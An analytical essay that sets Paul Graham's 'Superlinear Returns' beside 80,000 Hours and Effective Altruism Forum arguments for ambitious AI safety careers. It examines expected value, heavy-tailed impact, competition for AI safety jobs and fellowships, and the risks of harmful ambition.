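# Paul Graham's "Superlinear Returns" and heavy-tailed arguments for ambitious AI safety careers

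## What Graham argues in "Superlinear Returns"

"Superlinear Returns" is an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, published in October 2023. Graham (2023) argues that in many kinds of work the returns are superlinear, meaning that rewards rise more than in proportion to performance, so doing twice as well earns more than twice as much. He writes from his experience at Y Combinator, a combined investment firm and school for people starting companies, which he co-founded in 2005. In *How to Earn a Billion Dollars*, a talk to the Oxford Union, Graham (2026) says it has funded about 6,500 companies.

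A similar idea has taken hold among people who choose their careers to do good. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out, with evidence and argument, how their time and money can help others most. Many of them work on AI safety, which is research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people who want such work. Its advisers argue that a few people and projects produce much of the good, so altruists should aim high. Graham's essay is about ambition in general. He mentions benefit to humanity once, at the end of a list of things he thinks follow the same pattern as business, and does not argue the point.

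### Growth and thresholds

Graham's teachers and coaches told him as a child that you get out what you put in. He thinks they meant well but were mostly wrong. A company whose product is half as good as its competitor's gets no customers, rather than half as many, and closes. Graham says fame, military victory and knowledge show the same pattern, so he rejects the view that it is a flaw of capitalism that changing the rules of business would fix. As far as he can tell, every case comes down to exponential growth, thresholds, or both.

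Graham argues that growth is exponential when how well you do next depends on how well you have done so far. His simplest case is bacterial cultures. They are tricky to grow, but when they do grow, they grow exponentially, so a small difference in a technician's skill can lead to a very large difference in the result. He says startups behave similarly, which is why Y Combinator tells founders to watch their growth rate and not their absolute numbers, since those are discouragingly low at the start. He adds that neither biology nor custom prepares people to expect exponential growth. The newsletter The Diff, which recommended the essay, gave an example from finance, saying that stocks didn't really start compounding until the early twentieth century because companies had previously paid out most of their earnings as dividends instead of retaining them for growth.

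A threshold is a level of performance that a person has to reach before getting any reward. The winning team in a match gets one win, whether it plays slightly better or far better than the other side. A threshold doesn't require an opponent, since someone trying to prove a theorem either proves it or doesn't. Graham concedes in a note that a reward that jumps in a single step isn't mathematically superlinear, but he argues that it works like a superlinear curve for a rational person deciding how much effort to make. Before the step, the reward is below any rising straight line, and after it the reward must more than justify the effort, or no one would bother. That last claim is shaky, since people do bother with contests that aren't worth winning, and Graham himself later warns against them.

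The two causes often occur together. Crossing a threshold can lead to growth, as when the winning side in a battle suffers less damage, as it usually does, and so becomes likelier to win the next one. Growth can also lead to crossing a threshold. In a market with network effects, where each new user makes the product more useful to the others, a company may grow fast enough to shut out its competitors. Fame grows because existing fans bring new ones, but Graham thinks it is so concentrated because the average person can keep only so many stars in mind.

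Of the things that combine exponential growth with thresholds, Graham cares most about learning. It grows exponentially because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get. Some of its thresholds are modest, like learning to ride a bicycle, but others, like learning to read, speed up almost everything a person learns afterwards. The thresholds he values most are discoveries. Someone who works hard at the edge of one subject occasionally finds a whole new field and gets the first chance to make discoveries in it. His examples are Newton, Dürer and Darwin.

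### The formula

Graham argues that if a company's growth rate is proportional to its founders' performance, then the reward for performance *p* sustained over time *t* is proportional to *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. (Some stored copies of the essay lose the superscript and print "pt", which reads as multiplication instead of an exponent.) The simplest way to make the formula exact is to let *p* be the growth factor per period, so growth of 5% a week means *p* = 1.05. The table gives the size of a company that starts at 1.

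| Weeks | 5% a week | 10% a week | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 117 | 10 |
| 100 | 132 | 13,781 | 105 |

After ten weeks, the doubled growth rate has produced only 1.6 times the result of the original rate, but after 50 weeks it has produced ten times as much. This is why Graham says superlinear returns seem small at first and people give up on them too early.

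How steep the curve looks depends on what counts as performance. The faster company's growth *rate* is twice as high, but its growth *factor*, 1.10 against 1.05, is less than 5% higher. Graham's wording suggests that the company performs twice as well, but one could also say that it performs only slightly better, which would make the returns look far more dramatic. He admits in his notes that the borders between effort, performance and return are blurry. A somewhat deeper problem is that he gives no measure of founders' performance apart from the growth it is supposed to explain. His view that growth rate tracks performance is an impression from years of watching startups, though it may well be a good one.

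The formula also holds only while no resource limits growth. Graham's own counterexample is herding. People should have learned about exponential growth from it long ago, since more animals have more offspring, but grazing land was the limiting factor and herders had no general way of multiplying it. Suppose that both companies in the table could grow to 100 times their starting size and no further. The faster one would get there in about 48 weeks and the slower one in about 94, after which they would be the same size. Doubling the growth rate would give the faster company only a temporary lead, unless it used that time to lock the other company out. In a limited market, then, a lasting advantage has to come from a threshold.

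Graham knows that companies saturate their markets. Zerner's summary of Graham's earlier essay *Startup = Growth* describes an S-shaped curve, with little growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. In his Oxford talk, Graham works through an example of 15% monthly growth for 60 months, which multiplies revenue by about 4,384, and notes that this requires demand to be at least 4,000 times larger. He acknowledges that growth rates "tend to slow down a bit" but says that very successful startups grow faster than 15% in the first year and slower in the fourth, and end up in about the same place.

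That reply covers very successful startups, which are rare. Cummings (2014), in *Recurring Revenue and Week Over Week Growth*, applied the 5% weekly growth that Graham considers good to a business with $5,000 in recurring revenue. Its recurring revenue would reach $63,000 after one year, $800,000 after two and $10.1 million after three. Cummings's own software company, Pardot, grew solidly but came nowhere near those numbers.

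An article on startup growth from A Smart Bear, a blog about building companies, raises a more basic challenge. It argues that growth isn't exponential even at companies as fast-growing as Facebook and Slack, and compares the exponential curve with a quadratic one, in which size rises with the square of time. The difference matters for Graham's argument because, under quadratic growth, a company that moves twice as fast is four times as large after one year and still four times as large after ten, while under exponential growth that ratio keeps rising, as it does in the table.

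The best defense of Graham is that his general thesis doesn't need the exact formula. Four times the result for twice the speed is still superlinear, and thresholds produce lopsided rewards even without growth. This seems right, but the very large multiples still depend on a constant growth rate that real companies rarely sustain.

### Advice and limits

Graham's main advice is to seek work that compounds. Some work, such as building infrastructure or an audience, compounds directly because doing well in one round helps in the next. Other work compounds by teaching the person who does it, though it can feel like failure at the time. He says Silicon Valley tolerates failed founders because investors keep backing the ones who learn from what went wrong. So he tells readers to keep learning and not to restrict themselves to things already known to be valuable, since that would rule out unusual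 successes.

Graham doubts that anyone could ever predict with certainty which questions will open up new fields, but he hopes for signs a little better than chance. Research problems that seem respectable and boring rarely lead anywhere new. The fruitful ones tend to look mystifying and perhaps unimportant, because many people would already be working on a problem that looked mystifying and obviously important. He therefore prefers curiosity to careerism as a guide. He also thinks that opportunities for superlinear returns are spreading. In 1970 an ambitious person usually needed an organisation for money, colleagues and an audience, and organisations reduced the differences between people's rewards. Technology has since made people less dependent on organisations.

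Graham says that "seek thresholds" would be bad advice, because a threshold determines the shape of the reward but not its size. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has crossed a threshold but is no better off than before. Anyone drawn to a winner-take-all contest therefore needs a separate reason to think the prize is worth having. Graham suggests looking for something mediocre that people still buy, since they would presumably buy a better version. Even this can mislead, because the mediocre product may be selling only because of a monopoly, a regulation or the customers' bad taste.

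Luck is another limit. Preparation can't affect some of it, and it matters more for people working on their own than for those inside an organisation. Graham's remedy is to make several attempts, and to start early enough to have time for them. That helps only people who can withstand failure. Outcomes vary more when institutions are weaker, and Graham says that those who do badly will do worse than they would have before. He writes that most people "will be better off as part of the pool."

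He thinks ambitious people should try anyway if they know they are good enough to do better in a world where outcomes vary more, or if they don't know but can take the risk of finding out. Most people in the second group are young. For them the attempt is partly a test of their own ability, and it may be worth making even if it will probably fail, provided that failing does them little harm and teaches them something.

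This is in tension with Graham's claim that exceptional work is "a bargain even to try" because the prospect intimidates most people and leaves little competition at the top. Plenty of people try music, acting and sport, which are all on his list of superlinear fields. A curve that is steep at the far end is also comparatively flat near the beginning, so extra effort brings large returns to someone already close to the top but can bring little to those who start lower and stay there.

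### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Graham moves quickly among claims about one person's rewards, differences between people, and what somebody should choose. Much of the disagreement about ambition comes from failing to distinguish these claims.

Returns are superlinear for a person if performing better would raise her reward more than proportionally. Heavy-tailed outcomes are a feature of a population, in which a small share of cases accounts for a large share of the total. For example, if 99 people each produce 1 unit and one person produces 99, the top 1% produce half of the total. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends asking how heavy the tails are, for instance by comparing the top 1% with the median, instead of sorting fields into heavy-tailed and not.

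Graham writes that superlinear returns imply inequality, which is true as long as people's performance differs. He then reasons backwards and suggests looking for fields where a few big winners outperform everyone else. This test works reasonably well for ruling fields out, because returns probably aren't steep where everyone does about the same. It is much weaker for finding fields with superlinear returns. A lottery, for example, has a few big winners but doesn't reward skill. A salesman on commission who sells ten times as much as his colleagues earns ten times as much, so his returns are linear.

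The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safe job would certainly do 1 unit of good, while a risky project would do 500 units if it succeeded and none if it failed. If the project has a 1 in 100 chance of success, its expected value is 5, which is higher than the job's. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, its expected value is only 0.5, so the job is the better choice. Knowing how large the biggest successes are therefore isn't enough to choose between them without also knowing how likely success is.

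The probability has to be estimated from what someone could know beforehand. *Comments on Power Law Distribution of Individual Impact*, a reply to the view that a few individuals do most of the good, illustrates this with Einstein, who was a patent clerk without connections before he was famous. It argues that the kind of selection process 80,000 Hours would probably run is unlikely to have picked him.

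Graham's own figures show that the average return can be far higher than what a typical founder gets. About 30 of the founders he has funded have become billionaires so far, so fewer than one company in 200 has produced one. Yet 30 fortunes of at least a billion dollars, spread over 6,500 companies, come to more than $4.6 million per company. That average also covers only people Y Combinator had already picked from its applicants, so someone deciding whether to start a company can't take it as their own expected value.

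## The case for ambitious AI safety careers

The advisers' argument starts from expected value and from a difference between helping oneself and helping other people, and it doesn't depend on growth curves or thresholds. Its main statement is 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*. According to the reading list on the EA Forum's *Ambition* page, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd published it in November 2021. The organisation has since revised it.

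The current version asks readers to list long-term career paths and imagine how much good each would do if it went very well, roughly in the top 5% or 10% of possible outcomes. It then asks them to change or drop any path that might do serious damage, and to seriously consider the remaining path with the best upside.

80,000 Hours doesn't think aiming high is good advice for every goal. In a survey, more than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball said they expected to turn professional, but only about 2% did. 80,000 Hours argues that people who want to do good have four reasons to aim high that aspiring athletes lack.

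### Four reasons to aim high

People value extra money, friends and most other personal goods less the more they already have. Most people would prefer a guaranteed $10 million to a 20% chance of $100 million, even though the gamble is worth twice as much on average. 80,000 Hours argues that this doesn't apply to lives, because saving a second person matters as much as saving the first. A 10% chance of saving 200 lives is worth 0.1 × 200 = 20 lives in expectation, and a 90% chance of saving 10 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The 10% chance is therefore the better option, although it will probably save nobody.

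Taking on a long-shot project looks less reckless when many people do it. If 1,000 readers each tried one, about 100 would succeed, saving about 20,000 lives in total, compared with 9,000 if everyone chose the safe option. But this assumes the projects succeed or fail independently. If they all relied on the same mistaken idea about how AI will develop, they could all fail together.

The comparison also depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance of success, since the long shot stops being better below 4.5%. If someone who estimated 10% were as overconfident as the basketball players, who overestimated their chances more than 37-fold, their real chance would be about 0.27% and they would save about half a life on average. 80,000 Hours calls these toy examples and accepts that nobody will know the real probabilities with much confidence.

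The current version also says that some risk aversion is appropriate, because even charitable money has diminishing returns when there is enough of it. 80,000 Hours would give up a guaranteed $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but doubts that it would give up a guaranteed $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the first gamble doubles the expected sum while the second leaves it unchanged, which makes the second a bad bet if returns diminish at all.

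Another reason is that the best outcomes can account for most of the expected value. 80,000 Hours says that in research and entrepreneurship, much of the good a whole field does often comes from its few most successful people. Suppose that entering a field gives someone a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and otherwise leads to 1 unit. The expected value is about 11 units, and 10 of them come from the 1% chance. 80,000 Hours concludes that it can be best to act as if the best scenario will happen and basically ignore the others. This reasoning works only if the 1% estimate is right for the person choosing, and a field's average success rate doesn't establish that, as Y Combinator's founders showed.

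Aiming high can also show people that they are much better at something than they expected, and those who aren't can usually switch without losing much. The option to switch can greatly raise the expected value of trying an ambitious path. Suppose an ordinary career does 1 unit of good a year for 40 years. An ambitious path takes two years to try, produces nothing in that time, and has a 10% chance of then producing 10 units a year for the other 38. Someone who had to stay on that path could expect 38 units, slightly fewer than the 40 from the ordinary career. Someone who could return to the ordinary career after two years could expect about 72. This requires finding out within two years whether the path is working, which is realistic for a job application or a small company but much less so for research whose value may stay unclear for a decade.

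Finally, 80,000 Hours thinks long shots are neglected. It imagines an official who funds programmes that each have a 10% chance of an amazing result. There is a 59% chance that the first five all fail, and the official will then probably lose the job even if every decision was sound. Institutions with such incentives avoid long shots, so there is less competition for bigger goals. A nonprofit with a budget of $100 million is harder to found than one with $10 million, but perhaps not ten times harder.

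This seems the weakest of the four. The main evidence is a study in which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a relatively risk-tolerant funder of medical research, seemed to get better results than the more conservative National Institutes of Health. But the study is about institutions choosing projects, and individuals choosing careers may make the opposite mistake, as the basketball players did. For individuals, 80,000 Hours mostly relies on its impression that people trying to do good are more often underconfident than overconfident.

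### Limiting the downsides first

80,000 Hours tells readers to limit downsides before they look at upsides. Bill Gates risked fairly little by dropping out of Harvard, because he had arranged to be able to return if Microsoft failed. Savings, good health and skills that other employers want also make failure bearable and let people try again. Most of the failures that people worry about turn out to be mild when they look closely. Someone whose grant application fails, for instance, loses only a bit of time.

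80,000 Hours is stricter about harm to other people. A programme meant to reduce crime may increase it, and 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding projects that might have a big negative impact. This advice rules out dangerous projects before comparing expected values, whereas simply maximising expected value would mean accepting a chance of great harm in return for a large enough chance of great good.

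The rule is harder to apply in AI safety than in most fields, because people who work in AI safety disagree about which projects are dangerous. Some think the field has done more harm than good so far, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. People can't rule out the harmful options without first taking a side in that disagreement.

The article is more cautious now than when it was first published. The first version presented Sam Bankman-Fried as a model of aiming high, a year before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The current version omits him and lists several counterarguments, including that success may corrupt people.

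### From ambition to AI safety

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (Gertler, 2026) makes a similar argument about field-building, which means recruiting, training and supporting people who work on a problem. Gertler estimates that a few dozen people were working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand by 2025. He describes talent as often "heavy-tailed" and concludes that the field gains disproportionately when highly skilled people join. But he explains the term only by saying that top performers are considerably more productive than their peers, which is also true in many occupations where no small group produces most of the total output.

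Hiring provides a more concrete argument. Some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a few have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. The review says that this often leaves a significant gap between the best candidate and the second best. The gap matters because a person's counterfactual impact in a job is the good she does beyond what the runner-up would have done. If she would do 10 units of good and the runner-up would do 9, her taking the job adds 1 unit. If the runner-up would do 4, it adds 6.

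Field-builders can also multiply their impact by helping others enter the field. BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work in the field full time. In its review, 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of those now in the field about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member.

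The 10% is an assumption, but the conclusion could hold even if the true figure were much lower. At 1%, BlueDot would still have added about 10 careers with a staff of seven. A bigger problem is that the calculation counts every career equally, which is wrong if impact is heavy-tailed. Suppose the ten best alumni do half of the good that all 1,000 do, and that they would have joined anyway. BlueDot would then deserve credit for about 5% of the total instead of 10%. If it brought in even two or three of those ten, its share would be well above 10%. An adviser who believes that talent is heavy-tailed should care more about whether a course changes what the best people do than about how many people it recruits.

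Some evidence suggests that field-building changes careers. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked several hundred people in the field how they had chosen their path. More than 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important influences. Respondents may overestimate these influences in hindsight, and the survey can't show what they would have done otherwise.

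The review's best evidence of neglect is about unglamorous work. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 but only about 300 people for other roles. One policy fellowship received thousands of applications for a single round, but only a few qualified people applied when its institute advertised for someone to help run it. *AI safety undervalues founders* attributes this neglect to incentives, since researchers tend to get more status and pay, and better access to offices and advisers, than founders do. Similar incentives can also discourage ambitious research, because grantmakers can judge a modest project with results due in six months more easily than a fundamental one that may show nothing for years.

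This complicates the claim that competition thins out towards the top. In AI safety, it seems to thin out instead in work that fewer people want to do. Someone looking for a neglected opportunity might do better running a fellowship than trying to become a famous researcher, even though the second sounds more ambitious.

### Getting good

Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, puts more weight on skill. In *Your Goal Isn’t Really to Get a Job*, a post on his personal blog, Beard (2025) tells readers to choose a problem that is vast, neglected and solvable, and then to "get good, be known." He thinks too many altruistic graduates treat a job at an effective altruist organisation as the goal, when it is only a means of solving the problem. He recommends deliberate practice, quick feedback and side projects of five to ten hours that show which skills matter.

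To show how much there is to gain, Beard says that the top 0.1% of papers receive about 1,000 times as many citations as the median paper. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison of global health interventions, in which the most effective produced about 15,000 times as much benefit as the least effective for the same money, and about 60 times as much as the median. The comparison with the median is more useful because almost any intervention looks far better than one that does almost nothing.

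These ratios compare papers and health interventions, not people. One author can write both a famous paper and several that nobody reads, and citations are at best a rough guide to a paper's value. The health figures are a stronger argument for choosing well than for being outstanding, because a donor of ordinary ability can give to the best intervention as easily as to the median one. Beard thinks talent is "extremely right-tailed" too, but the ratios don't establish that.

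Beard also believes that people can change their position in the distribution. He thinks anyone reading his CV in about 2022, before he moved into political staffing and then career advice, would have placed him somewhere in the middle. His story is encouraging for people with ordinary CVs, but it also suggests that CVs are a poor way to predict who will do exceptional work.

How ambitious someone should be depends on how much difference extra effort would make, and an individual may be able to make almost none on a huge problem. Some advisers therefore go too far when they say that people's ambition should match the scale of the problems they work on. Nearly everyone would need to be more ambitious by that standard, because the problems include nuclear war, pandemics and AI that humans can't control. Scale only raises the value of whatever progress is possible, which is why Beard also asks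 whether a problem is neglected and tractable.

Ambitious people can prepare before they try to have a large impact. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* recommends building career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials, character and savings that help someone make a difference later. Suppose a person has only five years before AI changes everything. If she spends the first year training and is 30% more productive in the other four, she produces 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work instead of 5. A gain of less than 25% would not have been worth the delay. But if the value of research rises faster than its quality, a 30% improvement in skill could raise that value by much more than 30%. Heavy tails can therefore be a reason for beginners to postpone the most important problems until they can work on them well.

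### Other lessons from heavy tails

People who agree that a few individuals do most of the important work can disagree about how to recruit them. One approach is to look only for the very best, rather than for large numbers, and not simplify the message for anyone else. Others reply that identifying those people is expensive and unreliable, while spreading good explanations widely is fairly cheap and may reach someone recruiters would have missed. The choice depends more on how early anyone can tell who will be in the tail than on how heavy the tail is.

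People also disagree about how much ambition matters compared with judgment. Kwa (2022), in *Effectiveness is a conjunction of multipliers*, imagines Ana, a junior software engineer who earns $150,000 and spends a tenth of it on socks for her colleagues. If the benefit of money rises with the logarithm of income, she could do 40 times as much good by giving the socks to a homeless person with an income of $5,000. (The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to income, so the factor of 40 implies that her colleagues earn about $200,000.) Further improvements multiply the good she does again.

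When factors multiply, missing one greatly reduces the total, however well a person does on the rest. Someone who finds three tenfold improvements does 1,000 times as much good as before, but if she missed a fourth, she achieves only a tenth of what she could have. Working hard on the wrong problem is an obvious way to miss one. Multiplication can also explain heavy tails without growth or thresholds. The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, which can be very lopsided even if each factor varies only moderately.

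In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Putz objected to the idea that judgment matters more than dedication. Putz argued that if Bankman-Fried had worked 20% as hard, he would have made far less than 20% of his supposed $20 billion, because the economy rewards speed. Bankman-Fried is a poor example in hindsight, but the reasoning is sound wherever being first matters, and it resembles Graham's point about thresholds. It applies less to ordinary research, where a result that arrives a month late may be almost as useful.

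### How the advisers differ from Graham

Graham writes mostly about what ambitious people can get for themselves, so the advisers' point about diminishing value weakens his case more than theirs. If the benefit of money rises with its logarithm, a reward that grows as *p*<sup>*t*</sup> over *t* weeks is worth only *t* × log *p* to the person who receives it. Her benefit then grows linearly rather than exponentially. Someone who gives the money away avoids this diminishing value until the sums become hard to spend well. An altruist therefore has a better reason than Graham's usual reader to take a large risk for a superlinear reward.

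They also differ on how to choose work. Graham thinks people with enough ability who follow their curiosity far enough will end up in a field with superlinear returns. Beard starts by choosing a problem. Beard's approach seems right for someone trying to help others, since curiosity might as easily lead to chess as to AI safety. Graham's advice is still useful after choosing a problem, because curiosity can lead a researcher to questions that nobody has recognised as important.

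Graham and Beard have a smaller disagreement about boredom. Graham avoids questions that seem boring, while Beard admires the think tank researcher Thomas Hochman, who spent a summer and early autumn phoning state environmental departments about their use of flexible permits. Hochman called the work "objectively soul-destroying" and says it led to an executive order and a new law. The two views are compatible if the question is interesting and only the work is dull.

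Graham and 80,000 Hours differ on how long the gains from learning continue. Graham thinks knowledge grows exponentially. 80,000 Hours says that output typically rises two to five times over a career, that skills improve most between about 25 and 35, and that the returns to further investment then diminish. Even a fivefold rise over 20 years is growth of only about 8% a year. These figures describe typical careers, and Graham is writing about exceptional ones, but most people who take either side's advice will have a career closer to the typical one.

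Much of the practical advice is the same. Graham warns readers not to equate their work with a job, and Beard's title says nearly the same thing. Graham encourages people to make several attempts, and 80,000 Hours advises them to stay in a position to try again. Both recommend looking for talented colleagues and for areas that others overlook.

Todd's article came out almost two years before "Superlinear Returns", and Kwa's post came out about a year and a half before it, so the similarity doesn't mean that the advisers took their argument from Graham's essay. 80,000 Hours does recommend a different Graham essay, *Black Swan Farming*, at the end of *Be more ambitious*.

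## Objections to the advice, and the replies

### Competition for places

Advice that suits one ambitious person can turn out badly when thousands follow it. MacKinlay models this in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, using the example of Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months without pay while she looks for a job at an AI safety organisation.

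Job openings come up at random, and Alice has the same chance of getting each one. If she gets none within six months, she returns to her old job. Searching costs her about $50,000 a year in pay and career progress, so a failed attempt costs about $25,000. The new job would also leave her $78,000 a year worse off, counting the donations she could no longer make, so she should want it only if she values its impact at more than $78,000 a year.

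Suppose a year's search costs *c* and turns up *n* openings, and she has a chance *p* of success at each. If the new job has a net benefit of *u* per year and she discounts future benefits at a rate *r*, that benefit is worth *u*/*r* today. Searching is worthwhile if *npu*/*r* is greater than *c*, so she breaks even at *p* = *cr*/(*nu*).

Suppose Alice sees 24 openings a year, discounts the future at a third a year and values the job's impact at $100,000 a year, which makes *u* $22,000. She breaks even at a 3% chance per opening, or slightly less than one in three over the six months. Trying can be rational for her even though she will probably fail, because the job would have an impact every year, while a failed attempt takes only six months.

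Alice's lost salary doesn't affect what is best for the field, but the $18,000 a year that she would otherwise have donated does. MacKinlay assumes that the number of jobs is fixed, that employers can always identify the best applicants, and that applicants don't know how good they are. Under these assumptions, once there are enough applicants to fill the jobs, each additional applicant means that exactly one more person fails to get a job. The additional applicant helps the field only if she is better than someone the employers would otherwise have hired.

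That improvement is her counterfactual impact. If Alice would do $100,000 worth of good a year and the person she displaces would have done $80,000 worth, her counterfactual impact is $20,000, far less than the $78,000 she gives up. MacKinlay thinks that applicants who ignore this will drastically overestimate the value of switching.

How much good an extra applicant does depends on how heavy-tailed ability is. If the tail is light, a larger pool makes the typical hire better, but it makes the person they displace better by about as much. In MacKinlay's light-tailed case, a hire's expected counterfactual impact equals the average applicant's impact, however many people apply. If the tail is heavy, a hire's expected counterfactual impact rises with the number of applicants. For example, if people with twice a given level of ability are four times as rare, quadrupling the applicants doubles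 that impact. Many failed attempts can be worthwhile in a heavy-tailed field if they turn up a few exceptional people, but MacKinlay says nobody has measured whether AI safety is one.

Even with a heavy tail, too many people may apply. In one case MacKinlay considers, the best number of applicants for the field was about 30,000, but more than 400,000 people would have found it worth applying. He later revised these figures to about 11,600 and 178,000. The gap arises because an applicant loses little by applying once more, while the field loses her donations if she fails. The size of the gap is doubtful, though, because MacKinlay treats the chance of getting one particular job as roughly equal to the chance of getting any job. This gives someone who applies for a dozen jobs better odds than the number of places allows. With realistic odds, fewer people would find it worth applying.

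Places are scarce. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, supported 98 fellows in its *Summer 2025* cohort and now takes about 120 per cohort. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and getting in is nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Pivotal Research accepts about 3% of its fellowship applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1–5%. People can apply to several programmes, so their chance of getting into at least one is higher than any one of these rates.

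The chance of acceptance is higher for people who make more applications, but not by as much as independent chances would imply. SPAR, another mentoring programme, accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If the chances had been independent, eight applications would have given about a 50% chance of acceptance. Selection is also noisy. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application, and got into SPAR only after two mentors, surprised by an initial rejection, got in touch.

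The best reply is 80,000 Hours' claim that the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often large. An employer that loses its first choice may then struggle to hire anyone. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the person who takes it has a counterfactual impact close to the full value of her work.

80,000 Hours doesn't quantify the gap. Strong candidates tend to get several offers, which is some evidence for it, since employers have little reason to compete for people they could easily replace. But employers might also compete for the same people because they all trust the same credentials. And the claim is about candidates who get offers, whereas someone deciding whether to leave her job doesn't know if she would be the first choice or the two-hundredth.

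MacKinlay's practical suggestions seem right whichever side is correct about the gap. Alice could apply for a few jobs before leaving her current one, and treat a funder's refusal to pay for the transition as a warning. Or she could donate the $25,000 instead. A student with no salary to give up has much less to lose by trying.

### Ambition that does harm

Some failed long shots are much worse than doing nothing, but the simplest arguments for long shots count every failure as zero. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of saving 200 lives and a 1% chance of causing 3,000 deaths. Its expected value is 20 − 30 = −10 lives, so it is worse than doing nothing, even though success is ten times as likely as disaster. A startup's investors can normally lose only what they put in. As 80,000 Hours pointed out in the first version of *Be more ambitious*, the harm from attempts to do good has no such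 limit.

That version still told readers that Sam Bankman-Fried, the example it held up, had probably taken the idea of becoming a billionaire more seriously than 99% of them. It asked what would happen if they also took the possibility of wild success seriously. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, unable to repay its customers, and a federal jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

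In May 2023, 80,000 Hours explained how it had changed its advice. It regretted featuring Bankman-Fried as a positive example and now used him as a negative one in its article on earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). It had become more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, but did not rule it out. It had also added advice on accidental harm and on accountability for influential people, toned down its language about maximising, and started vetting its case studies more. It thought Bankman-Fried's willingness to embrace naive maximising had plausibly contributed to FTX's collapse, but it stood by the vast majority of its advice.

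These changes address only part of the objection. The original article already included a warning to avoid projects that might do great harm, but 80,000 Hours still missed the danger in its own example. Accountability is probably a better safeguard than more warnings because it doesn't rely on ambitious people noticing their own mistakes.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar charge about AI companies, arguing that some of the movement's most ambitious people had done harm by joining them, with Anthropic's early employees as the obvious example. The commenter thought that Anthropic started as a safety lab committed to not pushing the frontier of AI but then forgot that commitment, and that high pay makes it hard for people to change course. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* thinks research can also do harm, since even useless work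 takes up other people's attention.

Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, defends some of these jobs in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that a careful company among the leaders could test its systems for signs of danger and warn the world, use advanced AI for safety research, and lobby for standards that bind its competitors. He discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. He also accepts that AI companies can do harm, and that it may be very hard for a company to be careful and stay near the front.

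People inside a company may have less influence than this defence requires. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications affected which projects researchers were willing to start. And if someone else would have done the same engineering, a safety-minded person who takes the job speeds up AI very little, but may not make it much safer either. The defence is more convincing for someone who would do safety work that the company would otherwise leave undone.

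### Judgment and cooperation

Beard, the 80,000 Hours adviser who tells people to get good and be known, later wrote a post urging altruists to aim higher and work harder. His examples of drive included Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Lyndon Johnson. He said neither man's methods deserved copying in full.

A commenter replied that trust, coordination, good institutions and good judgment seem scarcer than individual intensity, and that a lack of intensity isn't the main thing holding back work on the biggest problems. The commenter also worried that stories about Huang berating his staff or Johnson manipulating people would make such behavior attractive to young readers, even though it destroys the trust that altruists need to work together.

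Another commenter agreed with Beard's argument but thought it put too much weight on hours. Working longer can at most double or triple someone's output, while aiming at something better can easily raise it tenfold. Huang worked long hours, but pushing Nvidia beyond graphics cards mattered just as much. The limit on hours is hard to dispute. The tenfold figure is only an impression, and a gain that large is possible only if a much better aim exists and the person can recognise it. A third commenter doubted that ambition helps so easily, since few people on $150,000 could reach $600,000 by working longer or negotiating harder.

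Long hours can also worsen judgment. One commenter had noticed that people who work 60 or 70 hours a week for long periods tend to lose sight of anything outside their project. Some of the commenter's ambitious friends had drifted into easier and less valuable work, such as starting an ordinary software company instead of studying the safety of AI systems that interact with one another.

Beard mostly agreed about trust and judgment, but wanted people to combine them with working extremely hard and aiming high. He was sad that top performers so often have bad qualities. He had mentioned Viktor Zhdanov, who drove the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, and Fred Hollows, who enabled millions of cataract operations. He said a post about only those two would have attracted far less interest outside effective altruism.

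That explains Graham's choice of examples better than it answers the objection. Effort affects how much someone achieves, but judgment also affects whether the result is good or bad. Someone on a harmful project does more damage by working harder, so it makes sense to improve judgment before increasing effort when there isn't time for both.

### Personal cost

Some readers thought Beard's examples could do damage even if the advice was sound. One had spent several years valuing happiness only as a means of doing more good, and called the result "a disaster". This reader worried that idealistic newcomers would sacrifice their relationships in the same way.

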